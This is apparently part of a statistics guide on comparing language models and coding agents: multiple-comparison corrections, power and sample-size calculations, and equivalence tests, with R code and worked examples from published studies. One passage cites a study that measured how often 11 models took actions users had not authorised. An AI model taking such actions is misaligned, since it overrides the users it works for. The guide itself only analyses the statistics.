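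A non-significant omnibus test does not show that the groups are equal. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents given no written guidance about a code repository, guidance that was always loaded, and guidance that was loaded selectively. The test shuffled these three labels within each task and measured how often the shuffled pass rates varied at least as much as the real ones. The p-values were 1.000 for Claude, which passed 24, 25 and 25 of 45 runs per condition, and 0.66 for Codex. With only 15 tasks for Claude and 17 for Codex, the test could easily have missed effects of a few percentage points.

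Some analysts run the omnibus test first and, if it is significant, test all pairs without correction, a procedure called Fisher's least significant difference. The guide *A4. Multiplicity Adjustments* generally discourages it except for very few planned comparisons. The procedure works for three models. With five, if one model is much worse than four equal ones, the omnibus test will almost always be significant, and the six uncorrected comparisons among the equal models will then produce at least one false positive 20% of the time.

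### Tukey's method

John Tukey's method controls the largest gap among all the models, and therefore every smaller gap too. Suppose that $k$ models are equally good, and that their estimates are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error $s$. The studentized range is the distance between the highest and lowest estimates, in units of $s$:

$$q = \frac{\text{highest estimate} - \text{lowest estimate}}{s}$$

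For five models, $q$ exceeds 3.86 in 5% of experiments. If an evaluator calls a gap significant only when it is larger than $3.86\,s$, the chance of any false positive is 5%. The standard error of a difference between two estimates is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so the equivalent z-score threshold is $3.86/\sqrt{2} = 2.73$. The threshold is higher when the evaluator must also estimate $s$ from a small sample.

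The Tukey-Kramer version allows for unequal precision by dividing each gap by its own standard error and keeping the threshold $q/\sqrt{2}$. Applied to a logit model, it compares estimated marginal means, which are each language model's predicted log-odds averaged over tasks with equal weight, as in the fifth column of the table above. In the additive logit model, the difference between two of these means is the difference between the two language models' effects.

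The comparison of A with E goes as follows:

1. The gap in log-odds is $0.676 - (-0.842) = 1.518$, an odds ratio of 4.6.
2. The two estimates have variances of 0.173 and 0.175 and a covariance of −0.008, so the variance of the gap is $0.173 + 0.175 + 2 \times 0.008 = 0.364$ and its standard error is 0.603.
3. The z-score is $1.518/0.603 = 2.52$. Without correction, the p-value would be 0.012.
4. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ gives $q = 3.56$. The range of five equal models exceeds this value with probability 0.087, which is the adjusted p-value.
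5. The adjusted 95% interval is $1.518 \pm 2.73 \times 0.603$, or −0.13 to 3.16. The odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 24.

Of the ten pairs, only D and E differ significantly after Tukey's correction (p = 0.004). A, B and C do not differ significantly from either of them. This often happens, so a list of significant pairs does not always divide the models into distinct tiers.

In R, the package emmeans applies Tukey's correction to pairwise comparisons by default:

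```r
d5 <- data.frame(
  task  = rep(c("easy", "hard"), times = 5),
  model = factor(rep(c("A", "B", "C", "D", "E"), each = 2)),
  pass  = c(18,6, 16,3, 17,4, 19,9, 13,2),
  runs  = 20)
fit5 <- glm(cbind(pass, runs - pass) ~ task + model,
            family = binomial, data = d5)
anova(update(fit5, . ~ . - model), fit5, test = "Chisq")  # p = 0.0035

library(emmeans)
em <- emmeans(fit5, ~ model)
pairs(em)                                 # Tukey
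pairs(em, adjust = "mvt")                 # estimated correlations
pairs(em, adjust = "holm")
contrast(em, "trt.vs.ctrl", ref = 2, adjust = "mvt")   # Dunnett, against B
```

### What is approximate with pass/fail data

Tukey's calculation is exact for normal data with equal variances. Estimated log-odds are only approximately normal, and their standard errors are estimated from the same counts. Both approximations are poor when a model has very few passes or failures, which makes the Wald statistics used in the comparisons unreliable. The estimates are also correlated because all the models share the same task effects.

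Hothorn, Bretz and Westfall (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference in General Parametric Models*, use the estimated correlations among the z-scores to compute how often the largest z-score, ignoring signs, would exceed the observed value if no models differed. The software estimates this by drawing many sets of ten correlated z-scores and counting the sets whose largest z-score exceeds the observed one.

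When estimates are independent and equally precise, the correlation between two comparisons is 0.5 in absolute value if they share a model and 0 if they don't. In the example, the correlation is 0.54 between D−E and D−B, and 0.08 between D−B and A−E. These values are so close to Tukey's assumptions that the simulation hardly changes the adjusted p-values. It matters more when models have very different numbers of runs. emmeans' *Summaries, predictions, intervals, and tests for emmGrid* says that the simpler adjustments are only approximate when standard errors vary greatly, and that among one-step methods the simulated version is always correct, though sometimes very slow.

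The method of Hothorn and colleagues still relies on the normal approximation because, as they note, the exact distribution of estimates in generalized linear models, which include the logit model, is usually unknown. This approximation is poor when one model almost never failed, and estimating the correlations between comparisons more accurately does not fix that. But the method accepts any valid covariance matrix, including one clustered by task, so an evaluator can use it with standard errors that allow for new tasks.

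### Which correction fits which question

Dunnett's method compares every model with one baseline chosen in advance, such as the model a company already uses. With B as the baseline, there are four comparisons instead of ten, and the threshold for z drops from 2.73 to 2.44. The gap between D and B has a z-score of 2.51, so it is significant under Dunnett's method (p = 0.04) but not under Tukey's (p = 0.09).

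The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. This limits the chance of any false positive, however the tests are related, but it is stricter than necessary. Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten tests, it multiplies the smallest by 10, the next by 9 and so on, and stops at the first result that is not significant. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences, so Bonferroni's remaining advantage is its matching confidence intervals.

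Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. For a rate of 5% with $m$ tests, the method compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with a limit of $0.05\,i/m$. The largest p-value at or below its limit is significant, and so are all smaller ones. In the example, the third smallest p-value, 0.0120, is the largest one below its limit, which is 0.015, so three pairs are significant. The second smallest, 0.0119, is above its own limit of 0.010 but is still significant because it is smaller than the third. The proof that the method controls the false discovery rate assumes conditions on how the tests are correlated. A full set of pairwise comparisons does not strictly meet these conditions, but the method usually works well there.

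These are the four pairs with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05:

| Pair | z | Uncorrected | Tukey | Holm | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 3.51 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| A and E | 2.52 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| D and B | 2.51 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| D and C | 1.98 | 0.048 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

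| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which of these models differ from each other? | Tukey |
| Which models differ from the one we use now? | Dunnett |
| Which of these separately planned hypotheses hold? | Holm, or Bonferroni if intervals are needed |
| Which of these many prompts deserve a second experiment? | Benjamini-Hochberg |

Published p-values do not always match the correction named in the table. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) compares five models and labels its p-values as Bonferroni-corrected. For Grok-3 against GPT-4.1, the table gives a p-value of 0.236, and the reported interval implies a z-score of about 2.06. With that z-score and ten pairs of models, a Bonferroni correction would give 0.40 and Tukey's method would give 0.24. The other p-values in the table also fit Tukey's method better.

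The confidence intervals in the same table are not corrected for multiple comparisons, so they can lead to different conclusions from the corrected p-values. The odds ratio of Claude Sonnet 4 to Gemma 3 is 1.83, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.84. This interval excludes 1, but the corrected p-value is 0.058. With Tukey's threshold, the interval would run from about 0.99 to 3.4 and so include 1.

### Choosing the family

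Every correction depends on which tests count as one family. The family should include all the comparisons that could have produced the claim. If an evaluator would have announced a winner whichever model came first, the family is every pair of models, even if the final report mentions only one pair.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compares the best-performing model with each competitor and applies Holm's correction to those comparisons. The baseline is therefore selected using the same data as the tests. If five equally good models had independent estimates with the same precision, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models would be significant 9% of the time after Holm's correction for only four comparisons. Correcting for all ten pairs brings this back to 5% or less.

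A difference can remain significant even after accounting for its selection as the largest of many. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often 11 models took actions that the user had not authorised. It highlights the 20.4-point gap between the highest and lowest rates, the largest of 55 pairwise differences. The interval from 11.8 to 30.4 points implies a z-score of about 4.3, well above Tukey's threshold of 3.2 for 11 models.

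A family of comparisons is most convincing when researchers define it before seeing the results. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) specified 273 comparisons regardless of how the models ranked: each of 13 decision models against each of 15 generative configurations, and every pair of decision models. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment not yet run, applies the Bonferroni correction within each group of hypotheses that share an outcome. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose a comparison after seeing their data, they reported all the pairwise contrasts, which lets readers apply their own correction.

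### Does correction cost too much power?

A common objection to correcting for multiple comparisons is that it hides real differences. In the example, A and E differ by an estimated odds ratio of 4.6, yet the difference is not significant under Tukey's method. Critics also argue that two language models are almost never exactly equal, so a test of exact equality guards against something that hardly ever happens.

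The loss of power from correcting for multiple comparisons matters less in large data sets. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) compared 18 models, and 146 of the 153 pairs still differed significantly after Holm's correction. Smaller experiments do lose power, which evaluators can offset by adding runs or testing fewer comparisons. If an evaluator planned from the start to test only whether D is better than B, the p-value of 0.012 needs no correction. A planned contrast can also combine groups. For example, comparing the average of three short prompts with the average of three long ones uses the runs from all six prompts in a single test.

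Another approach is to apply shrinkage to the models or prompts instead of the tasks, which estimates the sizes of differences without sorting them into significant and non-significant. The five average log-odds in the example have a variance of 0.69, of which about 0.18 is sampling noise. The remaining 0.51 is 74% of the total, so each estimate keeps 74% of its distance from the overall average, and the gap between D and E shrinks from 2.18 to 1.62. If sampling noise could explain all the variance, all five estimates would have shrunk to that average.

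The largest observed gap among many comparisons tends to overstate the true difference, even when it is statistically significant. Shrinkage addresses this exaggeration, whereas correcting p-values does not. However, shrinkage does not guarantee control of the familywise error rate. It is more useful for comparing thirty prompts than five models, because five models give only a rough estimate of the true spread.

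### Tukey's method in two studies of language models

Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2025), in *Large linguistic models*, asked four models to draw syntax trees for 30 ambiguous sentences, and three linguistics students graded every answer. A logistic mixed model compared OpenAI's o1 with the average of the other three models and found a significant advantage. None of the six Tukey-adjusted pairs was significant:

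| Comparison | Gap in log-odds | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 1.92 | 0.22 |
| o1 and GPT-4 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 2.55 | 0.053 |
| o1 and Llama 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.45 | 0.069 |
| o1 and the average of the three | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.71 | 0.007, uncorrected |

(The paper gives the last gap as 1.9, because the coding of its regression divides the difference by four.)

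The two analyses do not contradict each other. The last row is one test of one question, and it is convincing if the researchers chose o1 for this role before seeing the grades. If they chose it because it scored best, the p-value is too small. Scheffé's correction, which covers every possible contrast, including averages chosen after seeing the grades, would give a p-value of 0.06. The largest gap in the table has the weakest evidence because Wald tests work poorly when scores are near 0%. On another task, which asked models to show how words move within a sentence, o1's lead over each of the other models was clear even after Tukey's correction, with z-scores from 5.8 to 6.7.

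Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, compared three models with native speakers in 12 languages. They used 40 questions such as "did Mary deceive Lucy?", each following a sentence about who deceived whom. Each model answered all 40 questions in 40 separate runs per language, with three repeats of every question, and 40 people per language did the same. Differences between respondents varied by language (likelihood-ratio statistic for the interaction 1,282.8, on 33 degrees of freedom), so the researchers compared humans and the three models within each language.

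Humans were significantly more accurate than the model in 34 of the 36 comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian, whose accuracy Moskvina and colleagues call comparable to that of humans. But the odds ratio for humans against GPT-4o in Spanish is 1.17, with a Tukey-adjusted interval from about 0.90 to 1.52, so a modest human advantage remains possible.

Tukey's correction here treats the six pairs within each language as one family, so it doesn't correct across the 12 languages. This is the default in emmeans, which adjusts each printed table separately, though an optional setting also corrects across tables. Multiplying the p-values by 12 would change only one of the 34 results, the human lead over GPT-4o in Catalan, where the p-value would rise from 0.009 to 0.11. The regression has no random slopes for questions, so the small p-values apply to these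 40 questions and not to language comprehension in general.

Splitting comparisons into separate families can remove the correction entirely. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, tested whether humans and models could form plurals of invented words in four languages. They report Tukey-adjusted p-values for humans against models within each language, but a family with one pair needs no adjustment, so the p-values are effectively unadjusted. The only significant one, 0.008 for English, would still be significant if multiplied by four to correct for the four languages.

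Their comparison of the models' accuracy across languages is a real family of six pairwise tests, and correcting for multiple comparisons changes the results. Three pairs have z-scores from 2.06 to 2.52, which would be significant on their own, but their adjusted p-values range from 0.057 to 0.17. One of these pairs is Catalan and Greek, with an adjusted p-value of 0.07, yet the text states that the models did significantly worse in Catalan than in all the other languages.

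### Thirty testing instructions

A September 2026 experiment reused the zstd decoder task from the comparison of programming languages to find out whether instructions about testing help coding agents. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the decoder in Rust under 30 conditions. Twenty-six were prompts, including one with no extra instruction, one that added "Make no mistakes", and others that asked for particular techniques or tools. The other four were skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can open. Each condition had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at a higher level, and a run passed if its program passed every hidden test.

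Comparing 30 conditions with each other gives 435 pairs. If all the conditions were equally good, about 22 pairs would be significant at the 5% level without correction. If half of all runs pass and each condition has 160 runs, the standard error of the difference between two pass rates is 5.6 percentage points. A difference must then be about 21 points to be significant under Tukey's method, compared with 11 points for a single planned comparison. Even if all 30 conditions were identical, the highest observed pass rate would exceed the lowest by about 16 points on average.

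The results suggest that much of the ranking is noise. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly above no instruction, although the experimenter found the agents' behaviour indistinguishable in the two conditions. Most agents used the named techniques superficially and relied on ordinary tests. The two conditions just below the top both used a testing library called proptest, one by instruction and the other because every agent happened to choose it. This near-replication is more interesting than either rank alone, but the experimenter noticed it only after seeing the results, and two similar libraries ranked near the bottom. Whether proptest helps is worth testing in a new experiment. The experimenter also warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from the order.

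Asking fewer questions would have made better use of the 4,800 runs. Dunnett's method would make 29 comparisons, each against the no-instruction baseline, and would require a z-score of about 3.0, or a difference of 17 percentage points. The experimenter had also written down six predictions, including that test-driven development would do worse and that formal methods (tools for proving properties of programs) would not do better. Testing the nine formal-methods conditions as one group would combine 1,440 runs. But most of the predictions were that something would not help, and finding no detectable difference only weakly supports them.

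One skill, a popular guide to testing in Rust, scored almost as well as no instruction. Agents opened it in 153 of 160 runs. They passed all seven runs in which they never opened it, and nine in which they opened it late. The experimenter argued that the skill should be judged only on runs it had influenced, and on those runs it scored below average. If half of all 160 runs passed, removing those 16 successes would lower the pass rate from 50% to 44%.

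This re-scoring is unreliable because the agents, not the experimenter, decided when to open the file. An agent that was making good progress may have had no reason to open it, so the remaining runs may contain more of the difficult ones. Nearly all of the 16 runs were also at medium effort. The condition without instructions has no matching group because nobody knows which of its agents would have ignored the skill. The experimenter acknowledged this possible bias but still thought the overall pattern showed that the skill was ineffective.

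The fair comparison uses all 160 runs in each condition. If the skill has no effect on agents that never open it, all of the difference between the two conditions comes from the 153 runs in which agents opened it. The effect of opening it is then the overall difference multiplied by 160/153, an increase of 5%, so a result close to zero stays close to zero. For another skill, which agents opened in 108 runs, the multiplier would be 1.48, but the standard error would grow by the same factor, so the z-score would not change. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of reading a skill can put its text into the prompt of randomly chosen runs.

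## How many runs does it take to detect a difference of a few points?

The experiment on testing instructions used 160 runs per prompt, which was still too few to tell whether differences of a few percentage points were real. An evaluator can calculate how many runs are needed before starting, using rough pass rates, the smallest difference that would matter, and a chosen power. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of that size if it exists, and the usual target is 80%.

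### The basic formula

Suppose that two models have true pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, which differ by $d$, and that each makes $n$ runs. The standard error of the observed gap is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds $1.96\,s$. The observed gap varies around $d$ with standard deviation $s$, so if $d$ were exactly $1.96\,s$, half of all experiments would miss it. A normal variable has an 80% chance of exceeding a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. For 80% power, $d$ must therefore be $(1.96+0.84)\,s = 2.80\,s$. Squaring this and solving for $n$ gives

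$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{d^2}$$

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For a range of differences, the runs needed per model are:

| Weaker model passes | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39,200 | 9,800 | 4,350 | 1,560 |
| 80% | 24,600 | 6,040 | 2,630 | 900 |
| 90% | 13,500 | 3,210 | 1,350 | 430 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes a third more runs, because the factor rises from 7.85 to 10.5. If the older of two models has a very large number of comparable runs, its share of the variance is close to zero, and the new model needs about half as many runs as the table lists.

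The same formula gives the smallest difference that a test can detect with 80% power from $n$ runs per model. This minimum detectable effect is $2.80\,s$. In the testing-instructions experiment, the 80 runs per prompt at one effort level are enough to detect a difference of about 22 points between two prompts when pass rates are near 50%. Combining the two effort levels lowers this to 16 points.

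### What task effects save

The basic formula treats differences in difficulty between tasks as noise. If two models attempt the same $T$ tasks, with $m$ runs per cell, and the question concerns only those tasks, this noise disappears. The number of runs per cell is then

$$m = \frac{7.85}{T^2 d^2}\sum_t \left[\,p_{At}(1-p_{At}) + p_{Bt}(1-p_{Bt})\,\right]$$

In the running example with two tasks, the sum is $0.09+0.16+0.21+0.1275 = 0.5875$. Detecting the observed gap of 12.5 points takes $7.85 \times 0.5875/(4 \times 0.125^2)$, or 74 runs per cell. This makes 148 runs per model, compared with 246 from the basic formula. The actual 20 runs per cell are enough to reliably detect only gaps of 24 points or more. With the same variances, detecting a gap of 3 points would take nearly 1,300 runs per cell, or more than 5,000 in total.

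As a shortcut, an evaluator can multiply the basic number of runs by the share of variance that lies within tasks. This share averaged about half in the SWE-bench Verified runs, so telling 50% from 53% would take about 2,200 runs per model (between four and five sweeps of 500 tasks) instead of 4,350.

### Counting full sweeps

Bjarnason and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole sweeps of SWE-bench Verified. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of an agent's score between sweeps, each agent needs $2 \times 7.85\,\sigma^2/d^2$ sweeps. They tabulate the result for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiment:

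| Difference to detect | SD of 0.7 points | SD of 1.5 points | SD of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 sweeps | 36 sweeps | 51 sweeps |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine sweeps, or 4,500 runs, per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 sweeps, or 18,000 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues made ten sweeps for each configuration, which is enough to detect a 2-point difference but not a 1-point difference.

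The smallest numbers in the table are too low if the evaluator keeps only the sweep totals, because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. With two sweeps per agent, a t-test estimates $\sigma$ from four totals, so its power to detect a 5-point difference is about 45%, although the formula implies more than 90%. Analysing the results task by task avoids most of this loss, since 500 tasks provide a good estimate of the noise even with two runs each.

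All these figures apply to a fixed set of 500 tasks, so they are too low for a claim about software issues in general. If the true gap between two agents has a standard deviation of 20 points across issues, the smallest detectable difference with 500 issues is $2.80 \times 20/\sqrt{500} = 2.5$ points, even with unlimited sweeps. Detecting a 2-point difference would take 785 issues.

### More tasks or more runs per task

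When the conclusion has to cover new tasks, the variance of the average gap includes both $w$, the variance of the true gap between tasks, and the run noise $s/m$ (here $s$ is the sum of the two models' within-task variances). The number of tasks needed is

$$T = \frac{7.85\,(w + s/m)}{d^2}$$

The eight-task example had $w = 0.0095$ and $s = 0.41$. With these values, detecting a 5-point difference takes:

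| Runs per model at each task | Tasks | Total runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| 5 | 290 | 1,450 |
| 20 | 95 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 43 | 4,300 |
| Unlimited | 30 | Unlimited |

For a given number of runs, using new tasks is always at least as good as repeating old ones, but new tasks cost money to write and check. If a new task costs as much as $c$ runs, the cheapest design for comparing two models gives each model $\sqrt{c\,s/(2w)}$ runs per task. That is about 15 runs when $c = 10$ and about 46 when $c = 100$. These numbers are rough because the estimate of $w$ comes from only eight tasks. With only those eight tasks, no number of runs could reliably detect a difference below about 10 points.

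*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much scores can vary between tasks. In this benchmark, agents predict the results of laboratory experiments, for example by ranking chemical reactions by yield. The score for each task is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured orders, so 1 is perfect and random guessing averages 0. Thirteen configurations of model, harness and effort each attempted 100 public tasks once, although safety refusals left two configurations with fewer than half the tasks.

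On 86 tasks that nine configurations all completed, 49% of the variance in scores came from configurations doing well on different tasks and 20% from run-to-run noise. Most of the rest came from differences in difficulty, which cancel when two configurations attempt the same tasks. The variance of a comparison on $T$ new tasks with $m$ runs each is therefore proportional to $(49 + 20/m)/T$. If each configuration has run 100 tasks once, adding 100 new tasks would reduce the standard error by 29%. Repeating the first 100 tasks instead would reduce it by only 8%, and unlimited repeats would reduce it by 16%, the same as adding 41 new tasks.

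The noise figure is uncertain because it comes from five repeats of one configuration on 29 tasks, and four of those tasks produced 71% of the within-task variation. The wider pattern also appears in a simulation by Tu and colleagues, in which six configurations scored higher than the other seven. The six stayed ahead in 98.6% of 10,000 repeats when the simulation added only run-to-run noise to the scores, but in 69.2% when it also resampled the tasks.

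With few tasks, only very large differences are detectable. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five harnesses with small models on 18 tasks. A program checked the files each agent produced and gave partial credit from 0 to 1. For partial-credit scores, the evaluator replaces $p(1-p)$ with the observed variance. The score difference between two harnesses on the same task had a standard deviation of 0.34 to 0.58, depending on the model. With one run per task, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 times this standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{18}$, or 22 to 39 points on a 100-point scale. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 360 to 1,060 tasks.

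That was enough to detect the largest effects. With the smallest model, the researchers' own harness, Mingbird, led a harness called goose by 51 points. But the sample was too small to measure the effect of Mingbird's completion checks, which test the agent's work before letting it finish. Turning the checks off changed the average by 8 and 12 points with the two smallest models, and both confidence intervals included zero. Wang and Huang conclude that the checks do not account for Mingbird's advantage, which is plausible given how much larger the lead was, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 10 points.

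### More models, more runs

Tukey's method raises the threshold for significance, so each model needs more runs for the same power. For five models, the threshold is 2.73 instead of 1.96, and the number of runs per model grows by a factor of

$$\frac{(2.73+0.84)^2}{7.85} = 1.6$$

Correcting for comparisons between every pair of models multiplies the runs needed per model by 1.6 for five models, 2.0 for ten and 2.7 for thirty. If five models each pass about half their runs, detecting a 3-point difference between any two takes about 7,000 runs per model with this correction, or 35,000 in total. Comparing four of the models only with the fifth as a baseline, using Dunnett's method, lowers the factor from 1.6 to 1.4. These factors give 80% power for one particular pair, and the chance of detecting every real difference is lower.

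*Science Prediction Universe* compares 78 pairs of configurations with Holm's correction. At its strictest level, the correction raises the multiplier on the standard error from 2.80 to 4.26, so detecting the same difference takes 2.3 times as many tasks. Within the upper and lower groups of configurations, the minimum detectable effects were between 0.115 and 0.266. The six leading configurations had average scores from 0.393 to 0.478. That range of 0.085 is smaller than the smallest minimum detectable effect, so the benchmark could not be expected to rank them.

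### Rare failures

A small difference in percentage points can be a large difference in risk. Halving a 1% failure rate, for example, lowers it by half a point. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting this difference takes 4,670 prompts per model, and the basic formula gives the same number. Public collections of harmful requests are much smaller. Kaur estimates the power at 23% for AdvBench (520 prompts) and 19% for HarmBench (400 prompts).

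For rare failures, $p(1-p)$ is almost equal to $p$, and the formula becomes a rule about the number of failures. If the better model fails $r$ times as often as the worse one, the worse model must be expected to fail

$$n\,p_1 = \frac{7.85\,(1+r)}{(1-r)^2}$$

times. To detect a halving, the evaluator needs enough runs for about 47 failures by one model and 24 by the other. At one failure per thousand runs, that is about 47,000 runs per model.

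Larger ratios take far fewer runs. If one model fails in 0.8% of its runs and another in 4.1%, detecting the difference takes

$$\frac{7.85\,(0.008 \times 0.992 + 0.041 \times 0.959)}{0.033^2} \approx 340$$

runs per model. The expected counts are then only 3 and 14 failures, so the normal approximation is rough. Fisher's exact test would need about 400 runs per model. An experiment with a few dozen runs per model would usually miss the difference, so readers of published failure rates need the number of runs behind each one.

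Showing that one model's failure rate is low takes fewer runs than showing that it is lower than another's. If a model has no failures in $n$ independent runs, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate is the value of $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or about $3/n$. No failures in 520 runs gives a limit of 0.57%, and about 300 runs without a failure are enough to bring this limit below 1%. But a small test can easily miss rarer failures. A model that fails once in a thousand runs on average would have no failures in 520 runs 59% of the time.

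Kaur warns that prompts in these collections are often variations on a few templates, so their results are correlated. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 3.4 times as large as for independent prompts, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

It also matters whether failures are counted per prompt or per response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and its model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output on four of the prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that produce harmful output. The failure rate per response can't be calculated, because the card does not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

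### Simulating the experiment

No simple formula covers designs with unequal numbers of runs, shared bad days or several conditions at once. Simulation works for all of them:

1. Choose a success probability for every cell, including the difference that the experiment should detect.
2. Draw random success counts with the planned numbers of runs.
3. Analyse these counts exactly as the real ones, including any correction for multiple comparisons.
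4. Repeat a few thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Set the difference to zero and run the simulation again. The share of significant results should now be about 5%.

It is sensible to start with a case that has a known answer. This code uses the data frame `d` from the two-task example:

```r
power <- function(m, p = c(0.90, 0.80, 0.30, 0.15), reps = 2000) {
  mean(replicate(reps, {
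    s  <- transform(d, runs = m, pass = rbinom(4, m, p))
    f1 <- glm(cbind(pass, runs - pass) ~ 0 + task + model,
              family = binomial, data = s)
    f0 <- glm(cbind(pass, runs - pass) ~ 0 + task,
              family = binomial, data = s)
    deviance(f0) - deviance(f1) > qchisq(0.95, df = 1)
  }))
}
power(74)                                     # about 0.8
power(20)                                     # about 0.3
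power(74, p = c(0.85, 0.85, 0.225, 0.225))    # about 0.05
```

With 74 runs per cell, the simulation matches the formula. The evaluator can then add complications one at a time. To simulate a slow web service, for instance, the code would randomly label each day good or bad and lower the probability of success for every run on a bad day.

If the conclusions are meant to apply to new tasks, the code must draw new task difficulties and new gaps each time through the loop, and the analysis must use a method that allows for this variation, such as a t-test on the gaps. Drawing the tasks once, before the loop, gives the power for that fixed set of tasks, which may be much higher.

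### What a non-significant result shows

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but also with every other value in the confidence interval. The narrower the interval, the more the evaluator has learned. In the harness experiment, Mingbird scored 76 points with one of the models and a harness called pi scored 71. On the tasks that both completed, the gap was 0.5 points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −23 to +24, so either harness could be far better than the other.

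A similar result from *Science Prediction Universe* is much more informative. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.022 higher at medium effort than at maximum effort, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.074. The difference is not significant, but given this interval, maximum effort is unlikely to raise the score by more than 0.031. Since maximum effort typically cost 5.3 times as much per task, a buyer could reasonably choose medium effort on this evidence.

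Two results can agree even when only one is significant. Mingbird led goose by 25 points with one model (interval 11 to 41) and by 22 points with another (interval −0.2 to 44). Only the first lead is significant, but the two estimates differ by only 3 points.

Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, tested a way to rewrite an AI assistant's stored notes about its user so that different language models interpret them alike. They measured how far three models agreed on the facts for 172 invented notes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing ambiguities raised the average agreement by 0.009, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.033. The minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, three to four times the observed effect. They estimate that detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many notes.

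Vadnere and Lonarkar correctly conclude that the experiment cannot distinguish a very small effect from none. The interval also shows that an improvement above 0.033 is unlikely on notes of this kind, so a developer who needed an improvement of at least 0.05 would have good reason to try something else.

### Testing for equivalence

To claim that two models are practically equal, the evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the difference is at least as large as this margin, rather than that it is zero. The standard version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. Both are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

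For the two effort levels of GPT-6 Astra, the standard error is about 0.027, so the 90% interval runs from about −0.022 to 0.066. With a margin of 0.05, the test does not establish equivalence, because medium effort could be better by more than that. But a buyer deciding whether to pay for maximum effort needs only one of the two tests, whether maximum effort is better by 0.05 or more, and the interval excludes an advantage that large.

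The evaluator must choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because afterward they can always find one wide enough to call the models equivalent. In the two-task example, the 90% interval for A's lead runs from −2 to 27 points, so A and B are equivalent only within a margin of 27 points, which is too wide to be useful.

Equivalence takes slightly more runs than detecting a difference of the same size. If the two models are truly equal, 80% power requires

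$$n = \frac{8.56\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\text{margin}^2}$$

Near a pass rate of 50%, a margin of 5 points requires 1,710 runs per model, and a margin of 3 points requires 4,760. If one model is really 1 point better, the 3-point margin requires about 7,700 runs per model, because the true difference is closer to the edge of the margin.

### Power calculated after the experiment

After a non-significant result, some researchers put the observed difference into the power formula and report the answer as the power of their experiment. This adds no information, because the answer depends only on the p-value. If the observed z-score is $z$, the calculated power is the probability that a normal variable with mean $z$ exceeds 1.96. For a p-value of exactly 0.05, this is 50%. Every non-significant result therefore has a calculated power below 50%, so low calculated power can't explain why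 a result was non-significant.

The power of 0.3 for 20 runs per cell in the simulation above is observed power, because the simulation used the observed pass rates as its probabilities. It follows from the p-value of about 0.15, so it adds no information about whether A is better than B. Power for a difference chosen in advance describes the design. The reporting template in Kaur's paper includes this second kind of power but labels it "observed power".

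It is also risky to plan the next experiment around the observed difference. If A's true lead is 6 points instead of 12.5, an experiment with 74 runs per cell would probably fail to detect it. It is safer to plan around the smallest difference that would change a decision.

### Why small experiments exaggerate

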